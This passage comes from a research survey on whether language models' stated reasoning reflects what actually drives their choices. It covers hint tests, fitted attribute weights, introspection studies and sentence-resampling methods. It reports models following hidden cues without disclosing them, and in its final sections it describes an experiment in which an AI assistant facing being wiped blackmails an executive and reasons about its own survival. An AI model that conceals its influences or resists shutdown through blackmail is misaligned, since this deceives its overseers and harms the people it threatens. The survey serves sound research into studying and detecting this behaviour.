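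The scoring also leaves out ties that the model settles by chance. A model that guesses Yes and No equally often on both versions of a question gets half of each right, so its accuracy doesn't differ between them and the pair doesn't count. The rates measure a tendency to favor Yes or No that influences the choice without appearing in the reasoning, much like the tendency to choose the first option.

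Ambiguous questions can produce the same pattern. The researchers used an AI judge to remove them and refined the process over five rounds of manual checks, which brought the rates down from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. In a final check, one researcher still judged about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen rates are below 2%, so ambiguity could in principle explain all the contradictions in those models. One of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradictions, for example, concerned the area of Mérida, which is 27 or 59 square kilometres depending on the source. Ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%.

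Allowing the models to answer "N/A" helped some of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42% to 4.76%, and ChatGPT-4o's fell from 0.49% to 0.06%. GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly.

The charity could ask "Is Marsh a better choice than Doyle?" and then "Is Doyle a better choice than Marsh?", but it would have to score the answers differently. If the applicants are tied, No is the right answer to both questions. Only a tendency to answer Yes to both is a contradiction, and one pair of runs can't show that tendency, because a model that answers each question at random will say Yes to both a quarter of the time. The share of Yes answers to each question over many runs is more useful. If the model says Yes to the first question in 80% of runs and to the second in 70%, the shares add up to 150%, while a consistent model's shares could not add up to more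 than 100%.

Arcuschin and colleagues point out that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect in matters of judgment, because several arguments can be valid at once. A reader can look up a page count and find that it is false, but can't check a claim like "technical skill matters most" that way.

### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

In all of these comparisons, researchers have to work out afterwards what decided the model's choice. They can avoid this by introducing the deciding factor themselves and checking whether the model mentions it.

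This method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct answers, and found that these shifted the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Hase and Potts (2026) add in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that the models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined. Selective interpretation is easiest when the evidence supports two answers.

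*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young repeated the design with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used a subtler cue. A black square appeared beside the correct answer in several worked examples and then beside one option in the real question. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial models on medical questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer.

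| Study | Models | Influenced answers that acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google | 3%; 17%, 25% and 35% |
| Chen and colleagues, as Young reports | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; DeepSeek-R1 | 25%; 39% |
| *Faithful or Just Plausible?* | Claude; ChatGPT and Gemini | 51%; almost none |
| Young | 12 open models | From 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |

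The rows aren't directly comparable because the cues and the scoring differ. Young found that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies, so someone who reads only the reply would miss most of them. The newest commercial models are hard to test this way because a provider's summary may leave out a cue that appeared in the raw reasoning.

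Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a model mentions a hint mainly when it conflicts with where the reasoning is heading. In a close choice, a hint towards either option agrees with a good argument, so the model may rarely mention it.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful on questions where its initial beliefs were weak.

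#### Preferences on undecided questions

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, come closest to testing choices between nearly tied options. They tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, on questions with a cue to the user's preference, such as a political leaning. They counted an answer only if the model had not committed to an answer on the same question without the cue.

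The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a *tool call*, a request to an outside program such as an email search. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material. For example, the charity's director could tell the assistant that she prefers people from the sector, or the assistant could search her email and find messages in which she complains about accountants.

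Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning expressed a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 models expressed such a decision more often when the preference was in the user's message than when the same words were in a tool result. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also did so more often when the preference was explicit. The researchers also measured the share of all cued answers that followed the preference without the reasoning expressing that decision. This share was higher with tool results in every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool results and user messages by at most 7 points.

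An answer that matches the preference may not result from it. The researchers cued every question once towards each side, so a model that ignored the cue and always took a side would match it half the time. The match rates were between 43% and 58%. The preference may therefore not have influenced some of the matching answers that didn't mention it. If tool results also influenced models less than the user did, honest reasoning would mention the tool results less often.

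#### How often a faithful model should mention a cue

The same problem affects any hint test on close questions. Suppose the model names Doyle in 50 of 100 runs, and a remark that the director prefers Doyle raises this to 70. If the remark never pushes a run towards Marsh, 50 of those 70 answers would have been Doyle without it, and it made the difference in only 20. A model that mentioned the remark exactly when it mattered would therefore have an acknowledgment rate of 29%, which would look like concealment.

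If the choice had been settled and the same remark had raised Doyle's share from 2% to 22%, it would have made the difference in 20 of every 22 Doyle answers, or 91%. The effect is still 20 percentage points, but the acknowledgment rate to expect from a faithful model is three times as high. Keeping only the cases where an earlier run without the remark named Marsh doesn't solve this problem, because at ordinary temperatures that run is a separate random draw. The tester needs to measure the split without the remark over many runs before deciding how many acknowledgments are too few.

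Expecting a mention of the remark in all 70 runs is a reasonable standard for disclosure, since the remark arguably made Doyle more likely in each one. But such a mention wouldn't meet the contrast standard.

Hase and Potts use a score that penalizes both kinds of error. A second model uses the reasoning to predict what the first would have answered without the cue. The reasoning has to reveal the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer and must not attribute the answer to the cue when it didn't. The score is the geometric mean of the two success rates, √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly identified). A model whose reasoning always attributed the answer to the cue would score 0, as would one whose reasoning never mentioned the cue, if the second model relied entirely on that reasoning.

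They also compare this reader with one who sees only the answer, to test whether the reasoning helps the reader predict. They use questions with two options and one correct answer. On a perfect tie, the model's answer without the cue is equally likely to be either option, so no reader could predict it more than half the time, however honest the reasoning was.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to relying on hint tests alone, because reasoning that omits a hint can still be faithful. The director's remark, like the order of the applications, might affect the answer through the reasoning. The paragraph could then correctly report the deciding argument without mentioning the remark that prompted it. Zaman and Srivastava recommend adding tests that alter the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer.

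## Comparing reported weights with the weights that choices reveal

A tester can estimate how much qualities such as technical skill count in a model's choices by asking it to choose between hundreds of pairs of applicants who differ in known ways. These estimates are the model's *revealed weights*, and the tester can compare them with what the model says about its priorities.

### Estimating the weights

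For the charity's question, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a few attributes and describe imaginary applicants by a grade on each one: low, medium or high.
2. Pair the applicants so that each is better than the other in some respect. If one is better in every respect, the choice reveals nothing about trade-offs.
3. Have the model choose within each pair several times, with each applicant listed first equally often.
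4. Fit a logistic model to most of the choices, and keep the other pairs to test it.
5. Ask the model what mattered most, and compare its answer with the fitted weights.

The logistic model is:

logit p = β0 + Σ βf·df

Here p is the probability that the model picks the applicant listed first, and the logit is log(p / (1 − p)), as in the minibus example. For each attribute f, df is the first applicant's grade minus the second's, with low counted as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, so it runs from −2 to 2. The revealed weight, βf, is how much a one-grade advantage in f raises the logit. Σ is the sum of the products βf df over all the attributes. β0 is the logit when the applicants have identical grades, so it includes any advantage from being listed first. Fitting the equation means finding the values of β that make the observed choices most probable.

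Here is one row with invented weights, in which Marsh comes first:

| Attribute | Marsh | Doyle | df | βf | Contribution (βf·df) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | High | Low | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Sector knowledge | Low | High | −2 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| References | Medium | High | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Management experience | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.1. If β0 is 0.2, the logit is 0.1 and the model picks Marsh in 52.5% of runs. Technical skill contributes most in Marsh's favor, so it is the *fitted driver* when the model picks Marsh. Sector knowledge is the fitted driver when the model picks Doyle.

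### How often the named attribute matches

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied this method to four models, each with reasoning on and with reasoning off or minimal. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. The drugs, for example, had grades for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the goal was to choose the one with the best outcome for a patient over five years. For each type of choice, Freedman and Toni used 400 pairs to fit the weights and 100 to test them. Every pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and options, and each model answered each version three times.

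The model had to reply in one line with its choice and the most important attribute, such as "A. Safety." Its stated reason was one word, written after the choice, and much shorter than the paragraph the charity received.

The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test pairs. Simpler rules did worse. Adding up the grades with equal weights predicted 69.2%, and counting the attributes on which each option was better predicted 63.4%. The models' choices were therefore fairly systematic. But the attribute that the model named was the fitted driver in only 61.0% of cases, and the rate varied widely:

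| Model | Drugs (reasoning off / on) | Policy (off / on) | Software (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.5% / 72.2% | 80.4% / 85.2% | 61.7% / 77.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.1% / 60.3% | 55.4% / 75.0% | 36.8% / 55.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.2% / 63.3% | 70.3% / 78.9% | 59.4% / 64.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.8% / 42.0% | 66.3% / 45.8% | 49.7% / 42.9% |

The models weren't naming attributes at random, which would have produced a match about a quarter of the time. When Freedman and Toni replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

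Asking for scores instead of one-word answers made the models' reports more consistent but not more accurate. In a fresh conversation, the models scored how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1. The top-scoring attribute was the fitted driver in 61.3% of cases. Across different versions and repeats of the same problem, the top-scoring attribute stayed the same in 68.7% of comparisons, compared with 62.4% for the attribute named in the one-word answers.

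The 61.0% figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. For this comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the fitted driver as the attribute that best supports the option the fit *predicts*. In the worked row, the fit predicts Marsh, so the driver is technical skill. If the model chose Doyle and cited sector knowledge, that would count as a mismatch, even though sector knowledge is the attribute that best supports Doyle in the fit. The fit predicted the wrong option in 19.6% of cases, so such cases could account for up to half of the mismatches. The effect would be largest in close choices, where the fit predicts the wrong option almost half the time.

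### Close attributes and close options

Freedman and Toni also examined whether mismatches were more common when two attributes mattered about equally. For this analysis, they defined the driver as the attribute that contributed most toward the option the model actually chose, and measured how far its contribution exceeded the next-largest one toward that option. The attribute the model named differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Naming the second of two nearly equal attributes is hardly a serious error, so the 11.0% is better evidence of faulty reporting.

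This gap is between attributes, though, and a small one doesn't mean that the options were close. The invented weights from the worked row can produce either combination:

| | Marsh against Doyle | Another pair |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to the first applicant | Technical skill 2.4, sector knowledge −2.0, references −0.5 | Technical skill 1.2, sector knowledge 1.0, management experience −0.4 |
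| Gap between the top two attributes | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Logit, including 0.2 for order | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Runs that choose the first applicant | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| Closeness score | 0.95 | 0.24 |

The choice between Marsh and Doyle is nearly tied, but it would be grouped with the large gaps because no other attribute favours Marsh. The choice in the second pair is fairly settled, and two almost equal reasons support it. The 42.0% and 11.0% figures therefore don't show whether models report their reasons less accurately when the options are close.

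The paper and its appendices don't break the results down by how close the options were, although the fits would allow it, because each one gives a value of p, and hence a closeness score, for every prompt. The overall accuracy of 80.4% gives a rough idea of how close the choices were. A prediction from the prompt alone can be right in at most a share 1 − u/2 of runs, where u is the closeness score. The average closeness score was therefore at most about 0.39, so at most about two in five of the test prompts were perfect ties.

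### The fitted model is also a reconstruction

The main objection to this method is that the fitted weights are the tester's explanation of the choices. If they differ from the weights the model reports, the tester's equation could be wrong. Researchers who use such fits often make only modest claims for them. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimates the weights behind Gemini 2.0's scores for job candidates. It uses its regression to summarize average effects and doesn't assume that the model itself works that way. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits weights for 21 models that judge which of two responses is better, and states that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

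Freedman and Toni tried two other equations. One gave separate weights to advantages of one grade and of two grades. The other estimated a separate rate for each combination of differences, so it relied much less on the assumption that contributions add together. With these equations, the named attribute matched the driver in 60.9% and 60.5% of cases, almost the same as before. Any two of the three equations identified the same driver at least 93% of the time, so the choice of equation can't account for most of the mismatches. But all three used only the same four attributes, so none could detect anything else that affected the choice, such as the order in which the attributes appeared.

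#### Removing an attribute

Removal tests answer the objection better, because they measure what happens to the model's choice when an attribute is no longer there to influence it. Freedman and Toni ran them on GPT-5-mini with drugs, Qwen3-14B with policies and Ministral-3-14B with software, all with reasoning off or minimal. They either deleted an attribute from both options or set it to medium for both. In 314 cases, the named attribute and the fitted driver were different, which allowed a direct comparison:

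| Attribute removed | Choice changed after deletion | Choice changed after setting both to medium |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted driver | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| Named attribute | 36.0% | 30.6% |

When the fit and the model's stated reasoning disagreed, removing the attribute identified by the fit changed the choice more often than removing the one the model named. The fit was therefore usually the better guide to what the choice depended on. This doesn't show that the equation describes the model's internal steps, since many different processes could depend on the same attribute.

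The individual percentages are less reliable than the difference between them. Some choices would have changed even if the researchers had repeated the original prompt, and the percentages include those changes. The same noise affects both rows, so it can't easily explain why the fitted driver had the larger effect.

Removal is less useful for ranking reasons when the options are nearly tied. Marsh's lead in the worked row is only 0.1, so removing anything that contributes more than 0.1 to Marsh's side would make Doyle the usual answer. Suppose Marsh also had slightly better management experience, worth 0.2, and the references were worse by enough to keep the lead at 0.1. Removing either management experience or technical skill would then reverse the usual answer, although technical skill contributes twelve times as much. To tell them apart, the tester has to measure how much each removal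 changes the share of runs in which Marsh is chosen.

The removals also affected the models' stated reasons. In a further test with six attributes, about plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, setting one attribute to medium changed GPT-5-mini's choice in 9% to 24% of cases, depending on the attribute. It changed the attribute that the model named as its reason more often, in 17% to 43% of cases.

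#### Measuring the attributes

Real CVs don't come with grades, so a tester who uses them has to decide what counts as technical skill. A poor measure can create a mismatch between the reported weights and the weights that choices reveal, even if the report is accurate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found this in people when it compared the qualities that participants said they valued in AI responses with the responses they rated highly. The two were almost unrelated when the researchers measured the qualities by features of the text, but they agreed to some extent when the researchers used other participants' perceptions.

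Cao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking each model which of two responses had more of each attribute, such as clarity or detail, and fitting its weights to those judgments. The weights were very stable. When the researchers split a model's choices in half and fitted each half separately, the reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 is perfect. The charity could do the same by asking the model which applicant has more technical skill, then estimating how much that judgment affects its recommendation.

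### Models trained to hold hidden weights

Researchers can also deal with the objection by training a model to use weights they already know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. For each character, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100 and trained the models on 50 choices that followed those weights. The weights never appeared in the training data, and the models could not infer them from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

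The researchers then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated strongly with the hidden weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. They asked in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work out the answer from their earlier choices.

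The researchers also trained the models to report weights, using the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their own assumptions to go on:

| Weights | Model | Correlation between reported and fitted weights | After training in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights from training | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
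| Hidden weights from training | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Models' own assumptions | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Models' own assumptions | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The original models, which hadn't learned the hidden weights, gave reports that barely correlated with them (0.10 and −0.01). The best correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

This result looks much more encouraging than Freedman and Toni's, but the two studies set different tasks. Half of the hidden weights here were negative, so a model could do well by knowing only whether each attribute counted for or against an option. For weights spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gave only each weight's sign would have a correlation of 0.87 with the true weights if every sign was right, and of 0.54 if 81% were. Knowing the signs doesn't help with Marsh and Doyle, because everybody agrees that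 technical skill and sector knowledge are both good, and the charity needs to know which counted for more.

#### Whether the report uses the mechanism that decides

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to describe those weights, as a separate skill. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated this with open models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They use "introspection" only for accurate reports that arise from the process being described.

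They trained Qwen3 models on the same kind of choices and never trained them to report. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, accurate choices came long before accurate reports:

| Point in training | Correlation of fitted weights with hidden weights | Correlation of reported weights with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A model can therefore follow a set of weights quite reliably and still report them badly. The smaller models chose about as well as the largest one but never learned to report their weights accurately with the standard training.

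Atkinson and colleagues used these two stages to build 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported their weights. Training had added small sets of adjustable numbers to the models, so the researchers could estimate how much each one contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns of contributions on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

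They checked this by keeping only the added components that mattered most for one task and switching off the rest. In models that reported accurately, preserving a given share of the effect on the other task took 8 to 12 times fewer components. This is good evidence that those models used some of the same components for choosing and reporting.

The groups overlapped, so the measure can't be used to certify an individual model, let alone an individual answer. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't come from the process that makes the choice. They also tested only simple preferences with five weights. Both this study and Plunkett's averaged many reports to describe how a character usually chooses, so neither tested whether a model can explain a single run.

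### Predicting one's own flips

A model that can identify what its answers depend on should be able to predict when they will change. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one task, they showed a model two versions of a prompt and asked whether its answer would differ. They then compared this prediction with the model's answers when it was given each version separately.

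In one example, the model has to add two people's weights. Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times that, so the answer is 623. The second version adds a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, which is one pound too low. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that they would ignore the note, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini did so in all 10. Opus 4.7 changed its answer in 3 of 10, so its prediction matched what it usually did.

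Another task resembles Freedman and Toni's removal tests, except that the model has to predict the result. Opus 4.7 was asked how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle and told to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. It predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer the most. Removing it changed none of five answers, because the model had not been following it. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five.

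Zeng and colleagues measured how well 18 models predicted their own behaviour across nine tasks, then subtracted the score that a simple guess would earn, such as always predicting the most common outcome. On this measure, 0 is no better than the guess and 1 is the maximum. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147. Training improved the scores of three open models. But a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, so good predictions may come from general knowledge about language models. Some models, though, did predict themselves better than another model could.

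In an additional task, seven open models had to estimate the gap in probability between their two most likely answers to a multiple-choice question, or name the second most likely answer. This task comes closest to asking a model whether its own choice is a near tie. Including it lowered every model's average score, by between 0.008 and 0.040. If all ten tasks count equally and the other nine scores stayed the same, every model did worse on this task than a simple guess. A model's claim that its choice was close therefore needs checking against repeated runs.

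Close choices also make flips harder to predict. To limit costs, the comparison of 18 models used one answer to each version of a prompt. When an evenly split model samples its answers, half of these pairs differ by chance, and the model could not predict which ones even with perfect self-knowledge. The charity could more fairly ask how far the *share* of runs that name Marsh would move if Doyle's application came first.

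### Why good average weights can leave a close choice unexplained

Even if the fitted weights are exactly right and the model reports them perfectly, the best possible prediction of a single run from the prompt is right only 52.5% of the time when the closeness score is 0.95. High average accuracy can hide this, because a fit that predicts 80.4% of choices overall could be right 95.6% of the time on two-thirds of the pairs and no better than chance on the rest.

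*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) applies the random utility model described earlier to language models' decisions about immigrants. Each option's fixed value is a weighted sum of its attributes. When the sums are nearly equal, the random shock decides the outcome, and the weights contain no information about that shock. The shock may be large, since *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) suggests that smaller models' choices may be more random than the attributes can explain.

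Small mistakes in the weights also matter more in close choices. Marsh's lead of 0.1 is a small difference between large contributions. If the true weight of technical skill were 1.1 instead of 1.2, its contribution would fall from 2.4 to 2.2, and Marsh's share would drop from 52.5% to 47.5%. An estimate accurate enough to rank the attributes may therefore fail to show which applicant the model favours.

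The weights may not be constant either. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests an economic theory that the context of a purchase changes how much attention buyers give to price and to quality. The theory predicts that a context associated with pleasure will make quality count for more, so buyers who are nearly indifferent will be more likely to choose the more expensive product. Similarly, if the charity's prompt mentioned a recent fraud, the model might give technical skill slightly more than its average weight, which could be enough to change its usual answer.

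Two runs on the same prompt can still give opposite answers. A model that reports perfectly would name technical skill when it picks Marsh and sector knowledge when it picks Doyle. Each report would match the fitted driver for the chosen option, but both would fail the contrast standard because the average weights are the same in both runs.

The model may adopt a different weighting early in each run and use it for the rest of that run. Average weights can't reveal this because they combine those runs, but resampling from the opening of one run's reasoning could reveal it.

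## Re-running the reasoning to see what changes the answer

Revealed weights describe how a model usually chooses. To find out what decided a single run, a tester can change part of that run's reasoning and see how often the model still names Marsh. If it names Marsh just as often without the argument about technical skill, that argument probably didn't lead to the answer.

There are five main versions of this test:

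| Test | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer | Misses sentences whose effect comes later |
| Inserted mistake | Make one step wrong and let the model continue | The model may notice and correct the mistake |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless text | The odd format can change the answer by itself |
| Removal | Delete one sentence and keep the rest | The remaining text may make the same point |
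| Resampling | Cut the reasoning before a sentence and let the model continue many times | Takes many runs and an open model |

### Truncation, mistakes and filler

Lanham and colleagues used the first three tests in 2023 on a model with 175 billion parameters, whose reasoning averaged only four sentences. For the truncation test, they cut the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model for an answer based on the text so far. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

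Reasoning can affect a model's answer without making it much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but among the other sets tested, only the algebra problems had answers that depended on it more. Something similar could happen in a close choice, where no option is clearly right but the reasoning can still affect which one the model picks.

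In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and changed its answer to another option, 4.67%. The filler test replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model more tokens to process before answering but didn't improve its accuracy.

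Reasoning models now write much longer texts, and newer versions of these tests measure the effect of each step separately. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a step and then asks the model for its answer. It does this once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too. The second run helps to catch a step that seems to have no effect only because the earlier text already contains the same information. The method suits arithmetic better than hiring, because a reason such as "technical skill matters most" contains no numbers to change.

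Cutting or replacing text also changes its format, and this alone can change the answer. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, gave the open model Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and asked whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent. In cases where it should have stayed silent, the model chose to speak 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% of the time with it. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the removed text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, because disrupting the format pushed the model back towards its behaviour without reasoning. The changes after cutting therefore do not by themselves show that the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning.

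Mendi and Bent therefore used the filler results as a control. When they kept the first half of the real reasoning, the model's decisions moved back towards those it made with its full reasoning, so the content had a modest effect.

The charity's tester needs the same control. If the model tends to name the first applicant when it doesn't reason, cutting its reasoning short could change its answer from Doyle to Marsh just because Marsh is listed first.

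### Removing one sentence

Deleting a single sentence disturbs the format less, but the answer may stay the same even when the sentence mattered. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one step at a time revealed little, because the model could still recover the correct answer from the other steps. If the model writes that the job is technical and later that accounting errors would be costly, deleting the first sentence leaves most of the argument in place.

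Asking for an immediate answer can miss the effect a sentence has through the reasoning that follows it. Suppose the model writes, "I'll start with the riskiest part of the job." A tester who stops it there may find it still about equally likely to choose Marsh or Doyle. But if the model nearly always goes on from that sentence to accounting errors, and from there to Marsh, the sentence had a large effect. The tester has to let the model finish its reasoning to detect that effect.

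### Resampling from a chosen point

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a procedure that does this:

1. Record one complete run and split its reasoning into sentences.
2. Choose a sentence, S. Keep everything before it, and have the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each continuation has a new sentence, T, in place of S.
3. Keep S as well, and have the model continue another 100 times.
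4. From the continuations in step 2, discard those in which T means much the same as S, as measured by the similarity of their embeddings.
5. Compare the answers in the two sets.

Earlier work had resampled individual tokens. Sentences are easier to interpret, since each usually makes one point.

To measure the difference between the two sets of answers, Bogdan and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

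D = Σ P(a | T) × ln(P(a | T) / P(a | S))

The sum runs over the possible answers, a. D is 0 if the two sets contain each answer in the same proportion, and it grows as the proportions differ more. With only two options, the difference in percentage points is easier to read and shows which option gained.

Bogdan and colleagues tested an open reasoning model on ten hard mathematics questions that it answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. When they forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. When they resampled the reasoning instead, the sentences that seemed to matter most were those that set a plan or expressed doubt. Many of the calculations were necessary, but earlier sentences had already made the model likely to carry them out.

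#### An example with 100 continuations

Return to the two minibuses, and suppose the model writes "Safety should come first" in the middle of its reasoning. Out of 100 continuations that keep this sentence, 70 choose minibus A. Out of 100 that replace it with something different, 48 do. The estimated effect is 22 percentage points, with this 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.48 × 0.52/100) = 0.133

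The true effect is therefore probably between 9 and 35 points. The sentence almost certainly made A more likely, but the tester can't tell whether the effect was small or large.

Step 4 of the procedure matters a great deal here. Suppose half of the replacement sentences also put safety first. If the tester kept those, A's share without the original sentence would rise from 48% to 59%, and the apparent effect would fall to 11 points. Discarding them means the tester would need to generate 200 continuations to get 100 usable ones.

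Small effects take far more continuations to detect. Near an even split, having an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect requires about 1,570 usable continuations on each side, compared with about 75 for the effect in the example. Even reducing the margin of error to 5 points requires about 770 on each side. The runs that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one run for 5-point effects would take well over 200,000 continuations. At the usual 5% significance level, about seven of those sentences would appear to matter by chance.

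Small samples tend to inflate the divergence because it can't be negative. In the example it is about 0.10. Two sets of 100 continuations drawn from the same even split would have a divergence of about 0.01 on average, from noise alone.

### When the same point comes back

Resampling a single position has a weakness in common with deletion, because a model that loses one sentence about safety may write another a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how hard a sentence's content is to eliminate, which they call its *resilience*:

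1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and have the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are more similar than a set threshold, add one to the count, move to that sentence, and resample from there.
4. Stop when nothing in the new text is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

The final count is the resilience score. Macar and colleagues then compare answers from continuations where the content never reappears with answers from continuations that keep the original sentence. They call the difference *counterfactual++ importance* and measure it with the same divergence as before.

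The shortcut of generating many continuations and keeping only those that never mention safety would be misleading in a close choice. A run that is heading towards minibus B is unlikely to mention A's safety again, so this selection would favour those runs even if the missing sentence had no influence. Resampling each time safety reappears reduces the problem, because it keeps the text up to that point and replaces only what follows.

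#### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues used these measures to test whether a reason that models gave for blackmail led to it. In their scenario, the model plays an AI assistant that can read a company's email. The assistant learns that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, then generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

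The model's reasoning included sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", but these had little effect on whether it threatened Kyle. Self-preservation was the easiest kind of content to eliminate, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds, and removing it changed the outcomes by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For two outcomes near an even split, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Inserting such sentences also had almost no effect, while sentences that planned the threat mattered more.

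The sentences stating the motive therefore seem to have had little influence. Self-preservation could still have influenced the model in another way, since the model has the emails about the planned wipe whether or not it writes that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that self-preservation played no part.

The plans' larger effects are also unsurprising, because a sentence that proposes emailing Kyle about the affair is already close to the act of blackmail. Similarly, "I'll recommend A" would probably have a larger effect than "A is safer", although only the second gives a reason.

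The result may not carry over to near ties. If the model were evenly split between two options, noise alone would produce an average divergence above 0.001 to 0.003 between two sets of 100 runs. Unless the researchers pooled runs before comparing them, most of these outcomes were probably lopsided, and a sentence that barely affects a lopsided choice could affect a close one more.

#### Why hand-written edits had little effect

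In the same study, Macar and colleagues also compared ways of adding a sentence that might discourage the model from blackmail, such as one expressing doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were *off-policy*, meaning that the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. These included sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in a different context. To get *on-policy* sentences, the researchers had the model continue from the chosen point many times and selected continuations that expressed the intended thought.

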